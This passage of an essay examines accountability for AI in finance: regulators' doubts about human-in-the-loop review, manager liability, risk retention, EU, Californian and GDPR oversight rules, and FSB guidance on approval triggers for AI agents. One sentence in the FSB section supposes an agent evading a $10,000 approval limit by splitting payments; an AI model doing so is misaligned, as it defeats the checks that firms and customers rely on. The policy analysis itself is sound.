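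Officials increasingly prefer this sort of accountability to having a person approve each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for finance, thought overall accountability mattered more. In a June consultation, the FSB listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". She added that finance might need more sophisticated rules on accountability, and that nobody had settled who pays when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment.

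Banks would like fewer approvals too. At discussions summarised in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms favoured testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Their view calls for caution because they would save money if regulators agreed, but the evidence on overloaded reviewers suggests it has some merit.

Unlike the clerk, a senior manager can delay a launch, hire more reviewers or switch the system off, but he may not have the information he needs. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes firms in which the technology, operations, compliance and risk departments each hold part of the knowledge about an AI system. Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing* discusses an earlier survey in which only a third of financial firms claimed to understand completely the AI they were using.

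A named professional's stake can also be small compared with the harm. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the British bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress and a fine of £48.65 million. In 2023 a regulator fined its former chief information officer £81,620, about one four-hundredth of the redress, for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. The damage to his career was presumably worse than the fine, and other managers will have noticed it.

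Prosper, which sells regulated investment services, tells customers in *When the financial adviser is a chatbot, who answers for it?* that its senior manager "can go to jail". This makes the threat sound stronger than it is, because the closest criminal offence covers bank managers whose reckless decisions cause the bank to collapse, not bad advice about a pension. Prosper is right that customers of regulated firms can complain to an ombudsman for free and may receive compensation if the firm fails, which is more useful to a saver. Somebody who asks a general chatbot the same question usually has neither protection. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation fall outside British financial regulation.

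Managers also need to know what counts as reasonable steps. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice with AI. Legal 500 calls them invaluable, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers who cannot tell what would protect them may concentrate on collecting documents that show they were careful.

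### Keeping 5% of the risk

After the subprime crisis, American lawmakers required firms that package loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The effect depends on which losses that 5% covers. Suppose a firm sells investors $100 million of loans and could prevent $1 million of losses by spending $200,000 on better checks. If it bears 5% of every loss, the checks would save it only $50,000, so it won't pay for them. If it bears the first $5 million of losses instead, the checks would save it the full $1 million, so it will. But once losses pass $5 million, investors bear the rest, and the firm's stake no longer gives it a reason to prevent more.

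Some evidence suggests that the rule changed behaviour. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (2020), the economist Craig Furfine found that after the rule took effect, borrowers on commercial property had to put up more of the property's value and show more income to cover their payments. They also paid higher interest rates. These findings concern how lenders chose loans, which a stake should affect more directly than it affects default rates on either side of a credit score cutoff.

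The rule covered less of the market than this suggests. Regulators exempted most ordinary home loans, the kind of lending that had prompted the law, and in 2018 an appeals court exempted the managers of many funds that buy corporate loans.

A deployer could retain risk in the same way by paying the first part of every claim before its insurance pays. It would then keep a stake in ordinary mistakes but, like the lender who bears only first losses, have little reason to worry about the largest ones.

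### What oversight laws ask of the person

These arrangements move the stake without saying what the person in the loop must do, while oversight laws do the reverse. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that a person can understand and stop (Article 14), and deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). Htin's complaint that oversight laws require a human's presence but not the capacity to oversee is therefore unfair to the Act. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

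The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. McClune (2026) objects in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody has said who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement, and that the systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them.

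Since January 2025, California has required a clinician to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The state has no general ban on letting AI alone fire workers; Governor Newsom vetoed one in 2025, and legislators introduced a similar bill in 2026. But its privacy rules do cover dismissals. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software decide without real human involvement must tell workers beforehand, and let them opt out or appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The table compares these laws with Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

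| Law | Competence | Authority | Attention to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training, competence and support | Can reject the output and stop the system | Must be able to interpret the output; no minimum time |
| California, insurance denials | Licensed clinician competent in the medical issue | Only the clinician may refuse care | Must consider the patient's history and circumstances |
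| California, privacy rules on dismissals | Must know how to interpret the output | Can change the decision | Must analyse the output and other relevant information |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not in the wording | Not in the wording | Not in the wording |

Only the GDPR's wording would be satisfied by a human merely being present, and European regulators have interpreted it to require someone who can change the decision. California's insurance law goes furthest because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who signs a denial in about a second cannot have done, even with a licence and the authority to decide. No law in the table sets a minimum review time, limits a reviewer's caseload or addresses the overseer's own stake. A company can give reviewers all the training and formal authority that Article 26 requires and still punish them for disagreeing with the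 machine.

### What a payment cannot replace

Compensation is paid only after the harm has happened. The prospect of paying it can make a firm more careful beforehand, but the firm may still decide that a harmful order is worth the expected cost, or the order may come from a government that cannot be sued for it. In either case, only somebody who refuses to carry out the order can prevent the harm.

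Regulators are trying to keep a person at the points where refusal matters most. Reuters reported that the FSB's draft guidance in June called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as payments above a set amount. An agent might get round a $10,000 limit by making ten payments of $9,000, so the limit should apply to the total. The final version, described in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, is not binding. It asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and it drops a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", on the ground that agents do not reason like people. The comparison was also flawed because many controls on employees rely on the threat of dismissal, and an agent has no job to lose.

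Some harm is also too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would turn down a $1 million safeguard that eliminated the risk. Compulsory insurance of $1 billion would raise the expected payout to about $1 million a year, which might be barely enough to make the insurer insist on the safeguard. If the disaster still happened, about $9 billion of the damage would go unpaid.

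Breeden warns of a danger of this kind in financial markets, where many AI agents might react to the same event in the same way and turn a fall in prices into a crash. No single firm would have caused the crash or could pay for it. She suggests markets may need something like a circuit breaker to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a collapse. Someone would have to decide in advance when it should trip, and have the authority to halt trades that every firm involved still expected to profit from.
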